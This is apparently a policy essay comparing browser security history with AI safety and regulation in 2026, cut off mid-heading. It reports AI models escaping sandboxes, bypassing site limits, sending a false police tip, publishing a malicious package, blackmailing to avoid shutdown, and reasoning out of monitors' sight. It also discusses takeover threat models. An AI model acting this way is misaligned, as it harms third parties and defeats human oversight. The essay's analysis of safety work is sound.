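Harm came first each time. The worms preceded the memo, and the attacks of June 2004 preceded the release of Service Pack 2, which Microsoft was already working on. But harm alone can't explain the changes, because email viruses caused expensive damage in 1999 and 2000 without prompting a memo. According to The Register, it took "years of grinding public humiliation" for Microsoft to make even a simple change to its email program.

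Comparing servers with browsers is more informative. Businesses that bought Microsoft's servers could switch to Apache, and Gates acted within four months of Nimda. Explorer users had no popular alternative until Firefox, and their browser was unsafe on nearly every day of 2004. Microsoft announced a new version soon after Firefox gave them an alternative. These are only two cases, and Microsoft may have had other reasons for its timing, but they suggest that harm led to repairs when the people affected could switch to another product.

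How well the repairs worked depended on good engineering. Programmers already knew how to isolate untrusted code in the 1990s, so engineering probably doesn't explain when the repairs happened. However, faster computers and internet connections did make separate processes and frequent downloads more practical.

Harm has already led to expensive changes in AI. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and added monitoring after its models attacked Hugging Face. Customers also exert some pressure, because a business that uses an agent will notice if it lies or deletes the wrong files. They have less reason to complain when the agent bothers a stranger's website. Competition could make AI safer or less safe. A company that can show its agents are safer may win cautious customers, as Firefox did. But Firefox's users could read about Explorer's unpatched flaws in the newspaper, while AI customers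 have no equally simple count of the days on which each company's agents were unsafe.

### Containing and updating a model

Developers run AI models in sandboxes too, mostly during tests. But a capable model can search for a way out during its task, while a hostile web page can only do what its author thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

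Claude had an easier way out because its testers had left the internet connection open. Anthropic later searched its recent tests for other escapes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited various mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. The company also built a classifier that watches for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

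Hosted models are easier to fix than browsers were because users have no patch to install. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. By contrast, many computers still had the browser flaw that the Nimda worm exploited almost six months after Microsoft released a patch. Hosting also meant that the faulty GPT-4o update reached everyone quickly.

Open-weight models are much harder to repair than browsers. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete or change the copies that people have already downloaded. An old browser becomes less useful as websites stop supporting it, whereas a downloaded model doesn't depend on websites and keeps working. People can also undo the safety training in their copies. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of it from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Open weights help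 outside researchers, who can study a model's faults without the developer's permission and correct their own copies. But once an open-weight model with a dangerous ability has been released, its developer can only warn people about it.

### Correcting a trained tendency

Netscape fixed its guessable random numbers by replacing the code that produced them. Developers can't fix a language model that deceives people this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, not from a line of code they could replace. They usually train the model further on examples of better behaviour, then have to find out whether it learned the general lesson or only how to handle those examples.

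Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this on a serious fault in older Claude models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1 percent.

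Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in these tests before releasing it, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. This kind of repair can be worse than an incomplete software patch, because the fault survives in other situations while the test becomes less useful for detecting it.

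The researchers had much more success training Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These examples hardly resemble the tests, since the assistant is never tempted. Yet they reduced misbehaviour by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

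Kutasov and colleagues think the original fault arose because nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that an agent uses. When given tools and a dramatic situation, the model seems to have reverted to what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads work on understanding what happens inside models and was explaining why that work is needed, so he had some reason to stress the problem. His account is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that a well-chosen lesson can carry over to unfamiliar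 situations, but developers can't yet reliably tell in advance which lessons will.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives further reason for hope. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten faults already had public tests, and an agent can't use a test score to correct a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

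Software patches can also be too narrow. Netscape's 1997 fix for the spying script didn't stop a similar attack. But Netscape's programmers could read the code, see why the second attack worked and check everything else that used the same feature. Researchers are only beginning to be able to do something similar with AI models.

### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a number of cases in which Claude had done things on real websites that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

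- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in the summer. In most cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls persistence.

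In one case, police did not learn for almost twelve weeks that an AI model had sent them a false tip. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form to suggest that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the message in the records of the site, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

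Anthropic announced two remedies. It is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely, though the change may or may not carry over to other situations. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The second remedy works immediately and resembles the browser makers' habit of restricting features they couldn't make safe. But it protects the public only from Anthropic's tests. Customers' agents still use the live web, and tests on imitation websites may reveal less about how those agents behave there.

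Britain's AI Security Institute had to make the same trade earlier. It deliberately allowed internet access in its hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5 and used a version without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model took unapproved actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows live access as standard in its hacking tests.

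### When finding flaws outruns fixing them

AI may also make browsers and other ordinary software safer. The unreleased model that Anthropic used against Chrome and Safari also found critical flaws in operating systems, and software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it. Whether the software becomes safer depends on how quickly they make the repairs.

Someone has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Google and Apple can pay people to do this. But much of the software that everyone relies on is open source, and volunteers maintain a good deal of it in their spare time.

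Anderson's imaginary product with a million bugs shows why a backlog of fixes would matter. If AI helps the defender find 900,000 of the bugs instead of 100,000, the chance of having found the attacker's bug rises from 10 to 90 percent. But if programmers have time to fix only 50,000, the chance that they have fixed the attacker's bug is 5 percent. A defender who found 100,000 and fixed them all would be safer, with a 10 percent chance.

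Anthropic's model also worked out how to exploit the flaws it found, so an attacker with a similar model could do the same with any flaw that hasn't been repaired yet.

### Failures that leave no second chance

Microsoft could learn from Code Red because everyone could see the damage, and Microsoft, its customers and the internet all survived it. Some people expect AI's worst failure to be different. If a capable model pursued its own aims and prevented people from correcting it or shutting it down, nobody would be able to use the lesson to make later models safer.

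Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that each new frontier model had a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. After 20 such models, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 percent. People can learn from an ordinary accident how to lower the risk of the next one, but with irreversible disasters they could learn only from near misses, and only if they noticed them.

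Some people who worry about losing control of AI don't think today's models are malicious. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. He thought the choice between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would want after long reflection would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude.

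The usual argument for that combination of views starts with the point that people can correct a model's mistakes as long as they can recognize them. Once a model does work that they can't check, training may reward it for appearing to succeed. If it can also tell when it is being tested, it may behave well in every test and differently once it has enough power for the difference to matter. A long record of small, harmless failures would then be weak evidence about the risk of a large one. METR's view that Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly because of their limited abilities fits this argument.

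Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a path closer to that of browsers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that companies won't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A model that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would first have failed many times at smaller tasks. Because organizations adopt new technology slowly, people would have time to notice these failures and strengthen defences. This argument is weaker for a model that deliberately behaves well until it gets more responsibility than for one that is careless or incompetent. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as a much more speculative danger.

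The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small failures come before large ones and have the same causes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins that give each side some evidence. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository of Python code. It had recognized that this would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into one security company's systems.

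PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, and an ordinary spam filter stopped the false murder tip. Neither defence was designed for misbehaving AI models, so this is decent evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary safeguards. The newest of the three models involved in the break-ins stopped after identifying its target as real, while the oldest continued. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

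The evidence on visibility is worse. The earliest break-in happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Two of the affected organizations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Models are also becoming harder to monitor. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

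Anthropic found the first three break-ins only because it searched for them. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and had identified all three by the next day. The records were up to three months old by then, and they might have gone unread for much longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own accident.

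## Is the AI race under more oversight than the browser race was?

Netscape didn't have to show any government agency that Navigator was secure before releasing it, and American AI companies still don't have to prove to an agency that a new model is safe before releasing it in the United States. But they now have to publish much more about the risks, and a regulator in Europe can order a model off the market there. In June 2026, a US trade order also led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

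### What governments asked of browser makers

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which wrote the cookie standard, could publish rules but not enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had legal powers, but it began its work on privacy by inviting companies, privacy groups and researchers to workshops in June 1996 and June 1997. Much of the discussion there was about what the industry could do voluntarily. In 1998 the agency surveyed about 1,400 websites. More than 85 percent collected personal information, and only 14 percent gave any notice of what they did with it. The FTC asked Congress for a general privacy law in 2000, but a new chairman dropped the request the next year.

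Without such a law, the FTC relied on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Following people across the web was legal, and in practice a company got into trouble mainly by breaking its own promises. The agency closed its investigation of DoubleClick in January 2001 because it found no sign that the company had used personal data in ways its privacy policy ruled out.

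Customers couldn't expect much from the courts either. A typical software licence offered the program "as is" and limited any claim to the price the customer had paid, which for a free browser was nothing. In Washington, Microsoft's home state, a building company bid $1.95 million too little for a job because of a bug in its bidding software. The software's maker had already sent a corrected version to some other customers, but the state's supreme court enforced the licence in 2000, so the builder could recover no more than the price of the software. Browser makers could therefore leave customers with the losses, as the British banks in Anderson's survey did.

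#### United States v. Microsoft

The one large government action of the browser war was about market power. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft on 18 May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson published his findings of fact in November 1999 and ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, tried to monopolize browsers and tied Explorer to Windows. Two months later he ordered the company to split in two.

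On 28 June 2001 an appeals court upheld the ruling on the Windows monopoly but overturned the one on monopolizing browsers. It sent the tying claim back for a new hearing under a test harder for the government to meet. It also cancelled the breakup and took Jackson off the case, partly because he had talked to journalists about it. The Justice Department settled that November, and a new judge approved most of the settlement a year later, when Explorer had almost no competition left.

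Under the settlement, computer makers could hide Explorer and promote a rival browser without punishment from Microsoft. Microsoft also had to disclose technical information that other companies' programs needed to work well with Windows, and three outside experts monitored its compliance. The settlement addressed security mainly through an exception that let Microsoft withhold details if disclosing them would weaken systems such as encryption or virus protection.

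Yet Jackson had found that Microsoft's conduct made computers less secure. In his view, the company had mixed Explorer's code into Windows more than was useful to customers, which made it easier for a virus that got in through the browser to infect the rest of the machine. The settlement left that code in place. The law in the case forbids companies to keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals, whether or not their products are secure, so Microsoft could legally have won customers fairly with an insecure browser.

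The FTC did impose security duties on Microsoft in August 2002, though not for its browser. It accused the company of overstating the security of Passport, a service for signing in to many websites with one password. Microsoft agreed to run a security programme and have an outside expert certify it every two years. The case again depended on what Microsoft had promised, so the FTC would have found it harder to pursue a company that had said nothing about security.

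### What binds an AI developer now

The table gives the position in December 2026. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's testing body for AI.

| Source of oversight | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document each model; for the most capable, test it, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the European market |
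| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents | The state attorney general; an emergency office receives incident reports | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | The state attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
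| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Much the same, plus annual audits and, for the largest developers, an outside verifier | The Commerce Department and verifiers it licenses | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| US and UK government testing | None, since companies take part voluntarily | CAISI; the UK's AI Security Institute | None | No |
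| FTC investigation | No unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it later | Not in advance |

#### Europe

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks as well as describe them. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

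The Act doesn't define how much risk is too much, but a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 adds some detail. Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it would accept, and should not go ahead with a model that exceeds that limit. So the European regulator, the AI Office, can hold a developer to a limit on risk, but the developer drafts the limit. The AI Office can object that the limit is too generous, and how firmly it is willing to do so will matter more than the wording.

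#### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

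A large developer also has to do what its published framework promises, so companies' voluntary policies now have some legal force in California. But a company can obey the law by following a weak framework, and it can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York and California both enacted disclosure rules, but neither enacted the stricter safety standard its legislature had passed. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. California's legislature had passed a similar prohibition in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

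Illinois followed in 2026 with its own frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Congress hasn't passed a comparable law.

#### Who pays for the damage

AI companies still use contract terms that resemble the old software licences. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 limited its liability to a user to $100 or a year's payments, whichever was greater. American judges may not always enforce such limits when someone is hurt, and a third party harmed by an AI agent has not agreed to them.

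Europe has gone further with a new directive that puts software, including AI, under the same liability rules as other products if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect injures someone or destroys their personal data, the maker has to pay even if it wasn't careless, and it can't use a licence to avoid paying. The directive is close to the rule that made American banks careful about cash machines, though it mostly protects individuals, not businesses.

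### Voluntary tests and a compulsory shutdown

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a way for the government to examine powerful models before their release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other selected partners get the model. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

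Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the White House reviewed a draft of the rules with several companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the draft did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, and it left out open-weight models. The omission is a weakness because nobody can recall those models after a mistake. But the most capable models are hosted, so a review limited to hosted models would still cover those most likely to have new and dangerous abilities.

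CAISI was already testing models under voluntary agreements with major developers, mainly for risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that the order "expands the national-security audience, not the legal authority". Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Its testers can learn a great deal, as they did when Claude Mythos 5 pressured a real programmer with fake accounts, but a developer can release the model regardless of what they find.

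These tests are still an improvement on the 1990s. Netscape turned down an outside review of its encryption, and no government laboratory tested browsers before release to see whether a web page could take over a computer.

Ten days after the executive order, the government turned to export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Fortune, 2026). The department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

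So the US government can get a model off the market very quickly, without any law written for AI. But the episode is a poor example of safety regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not made the order public, so other developers couldn't learn from it what to do differently. Export rules also restrict who receives a model, and the nationality of its users hardly matters if the model escapes its developer's control.

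Like the encryption export rules of the 1990s, the 2026 order treated the danger as foreign, but it at least didn't require Anthropic to weaken a protection.

### The FTC's investigation

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

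The FTC has the same legal power here that it used against Microsoft over Passport. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order that lasts for years and fine the company for breaking it. An order can also apply to the product itself. In 2021, one required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper permission.

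AI developers have made far more safety promises than browser makers did, in frameworks, system cards and launch announcements, so the FTC has more statements to check. The risk is that lawyers will want vaguer promises to keep their companies out of trouble. SB 53 and the AI Act reduce that risk by making some disclosures compulsory.

### What Congress has considered

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill contains the strongest set of powers over AI that any American legislature has seriously discussed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains how those powers would work.

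The duties increase with a company's size. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on it and tell the government about critical incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier, who could see its unredacted records at any time.

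The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, not just whether it had followed its own policy. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

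This arrangement shares a weakness with the testing schemes that Anderson criticized, because the developer would choose and pay its verifier. The bill's sponsors seem to have seen the problem. The government would license the verifiers, the law would punish false statements in their reports, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. These safeguards make the design better than the earlier schemes, though the developer would still pay for its own inspection.

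The standard is also looser than it sounds. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose people expected a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost $100 billion. A verifier who only compared expected benefits with expected losses would pass the model at any chance of disaster below 20 percent, and no one would license a nuclear power station on those terms. A sensible verifier would probably be stricter, but the developer would have a good argument that the law didn't require it.

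None of this is in force. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Senators were working on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report on the talks, which involved the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The developer could appeal to a federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should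 test the models, and they had not published any text.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must start again. Democrats won control of both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### Pressure in the other direction

All of these federal proposals would also override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought it could override all three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic risk,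 audits and incident reports for frontier models, but leave them free to regulate how businesses use AI and to protect children.

Companies reasonably complain about having to follow several slightly different laws, and one strong federal law could protect people better than three weak state ones. The FRONTIER Act looks good for safety on balance, since states would lose disclosure rules but the federal government would gain the power to stop a dangerous model. It would be bad for safety if Congress dropped the emergency powers in negotiation and kept the override of state rules. The Trump administration has also opposed state rules in court, with the Justice Department joining xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes.

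#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has also acted against a developer that wanted to limit how its models were used. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

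The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a California court had taken nearly the opposite view of a parallel designation, finding it illegal retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point, because an army can't let a supplier decide during a war which missions its equipment will perform. But the dispute also gives other developers a commercial reason to promise fewer limits. Nothing like this happened in the browser war, when the government was an ordinary customer for most of what Netscape and Microsoft sold.

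#### The United States and China

People often argue that if American AI developers are too careful, a foreign power will take the lead. No one made that argument about browsers, as Netscape and Microsoft were both American. The June executive order lists "global AI dominance" as an aim and attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. In the race model, this rivalry between countries raises enmity, because each government may see the other's success as a disaster in itself.

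Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models under a stricter approval system than any in the United States, which doesn't fit the claim that regulation means losing. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. Much of this process concerns political content, so approval doesn't prove that a model is safe.

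The US and Chinese governments started to talk in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

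The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far, because each government could learn from accidents it wouldn't otherwise hear about. The announcements don't commit developers in either country to test a model longer or hold one back.

### Three failures checked against the rules

Governments began to oversee AI much sooner than they did browser security, and with safety in mind from the start. But most of the American rules in force or about to take effect require a company to disclose its risks and do what it said it would do. Applying these rules to past failures shows how that differs from requiring safety.

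In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. California's law, already in force, required the company at most to publish and explain the change, which it did. The European code would let a regulator ask whether the new policy still set an acceptable limit. Only the proposed FRONTIER Act would require a verifier outside both the company and the government to judge whether the remaining precautions were good enough.

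OpenAI might have had no duty under SB 53 to report its most serious accident, the attack on Hugging Face in July. Most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act counts a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody is injured, and the European code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

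OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic then looked for similar accidents at its own company. This and Jo's finding that publicity speeds up browser patches are decent arguments for rules that only require disclosure. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let companies redact trade secrets, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the redacted evidence may be the most informative.

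The laws on frontier models protect least against prompt injection, the failure that most resembles the browser flaws of the 1990s. Even if an agentic browser leaked a hundred thousand people's email, the harm would fall far short of the 50-death threshold and may well fall below the $1 billion damage threshold. OpenAI's candid warning about Atlas also makes a deception case harder to bring.

A European law written for ordinary software may do more. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers browsers. From December 2027, 33 years after Navigator's release, companies selling browsers in Europe will have to ship them without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide security updates. These duties depend on an assessment of the risks, so regulators will have some room for judgement. If they decide that prompt injection is a known exploitable flaw,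 companies may have to limit what the agents in browsers sold there can do until someone finds a reliable fix.

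## Are customers as locked in to AI products as they were to browsers?

Where the law does little to make a product safe, customers may still be able to switch to a safer one. Many Explorer users found that hard because of lock-in, which means that switching takes more money or effort than it seems worth. Most AI customers can switch more easily, but that could make AI companies either more careful or more hurried.

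### How Explorer kept its users

Explorer kept its users partly because of how it was distributed. It came free with Windows, so Windows users who already had a working browser had to find out about Navigator, download it over a slow telephone line and install it. Microsoft also gave Explorer away for Macintosh and Unix computers. Chan and colleagues quote a history of computing that describes this as a way to prevent a commercial market for browsers from ever emerging. Microsoft could afford it because it still sold operating systems, whereas Netscape needed the income from its internet software.

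Companies also came to depend on Explorer. Once nearly everyone had it, they built websites and office programs that worked in no other browser, often because these used ActiveX controls. An employee could install another browser in a few minutes but might still need Explorer to file an expenses claim. The employer had to pay programmers to rewrite these sites and programs before it could get rid of Explorer.

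Microsoft released the first six versions of Explorer in about six years, ending with version 6 in August 2001. Version 7 didn't come out until October 2006. Microsoft patched version 6 and tightened its security in 2004, but web designers had to work with essentially the same browser for five years. Version 7 added tabs, which let people keep several pages open in one window. Firefox had offered tabs since its first release.

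The lack of a serious rival is the obvious explanation for Explorer's stagnation, though probably not the only one. Microsoft may also have had a reason not to improve it, because a much better browser could have drawn programmers away from Windows, its main product. An AI company, by contrast, sells access to the model itself and earns more when the model improves. No AI company yet has customers as captive as Explorer's were, so nobody knows whether one that did would stagnate in the same way.

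### ActiveX in South Korea

Lock-in kept a weak security design in use in South Korea for decades. In the 1990s, American export rules limited the encryption in browsers sold abroad, so a South Korean government agency developed its own 128-bit method, SEED, in 1998. The next year the government launched an online banking system in which customers signed their payments with officially regulated digital certificates. Browsers supported neither SEED nor the signatures, so the banks gave customers extra software. They wrote it as ActiveX controls because most people already used Explorer. Twenty banks had joined the system by the end of 2000, according to *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011).

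After the United States lifted its export limits, ordinary browsers could have done the encryption, but the banks kept the extra software. *South Korea's online security dead end* (2023) suggests that the limits had left a lasting distrust of American security technology. Nation Thailand's *Can Korea successfully ditch ActiveX once and for all?* attributes this to the government, banks and credit card companies continuing to build their services on ActiveX.

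Kim and colleagues thought the security programs required by the Korean system brought a modest improvement at best, although they made it look safer than its foreign counterparts. Customers had to install an encryption program, a virus scanner, a firewall and a program that scrambled their typing. In a government survey, 98 percent of people kept the secret key for their certificate on a hard disk or a removable memory stick, where only a password protected it. Two hackers recorded such passwords and stole about $386,000 from 86 accounts. The firewall ran only while the customer was banking, so a malicious program could send out stolen data afterward.

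Meanwhile, Koreans couldn't bank with the safer browsers that people elsewhere were adopting, and Explorer still accounted for more than 90 percent of browser use in the country. In one of the researchers' surveys, about half the participants used another browser for everything except banking but still depended on Explorer for that. Some even restarted their computers from Linux into Windows to reach their bank. These were mostly young, well-educated people.

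Microsoft began to phase out ActiveX in 2015, and South Korean law no longer requires the extra software, but the design survived. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues) describes how the replacement programs run permanently on the customer's computer and take requests from the bank's web page, which lets the page reach files and devices that the browser's sandbox would normally block. Of 17 leading banks, 13 told customers they had to install such programs, although two of the 13 let people log in without them.

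Yun and colleagues found 19 flaws in these programs, which the makers have since patched. One flaw let a hostile website record a person's typing through software meant to prevent it. In 2023, North Korean hackers used other flaws in such programs to spread malware. The patches only protect people who install them, and 48 volunteers had an average of nine of these programs on their computers, many in versions from 2022 or earlier. In a separate survey of 400 people, 97 percent of those who banked online had installed the software, and 59 percent didn't understand what it did.

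Government policy did more than Microsoft's strategy to make Explorer compulsory in South Korea, so the case is weak evidence of how often companies create such dependence. It is much better evidence of how long a weak design can last once banks, software makers and customers have adjusted to it. Chan and colleagues describe the burden of changing browsers as minimal, such as losing bookmarks and saved form entries. That was true for people who only read the news, but Koreans needed Explorer to pay bills online.

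Kim and colleagues recommended that bank regulators require an outcome, such as customers losing no money to fraud, and let the banks choose the technology. The same advice applies to AI, because a law that required a specific safeguard could keep it in use long after better ones were available.

### Why a single AI winner is less likely

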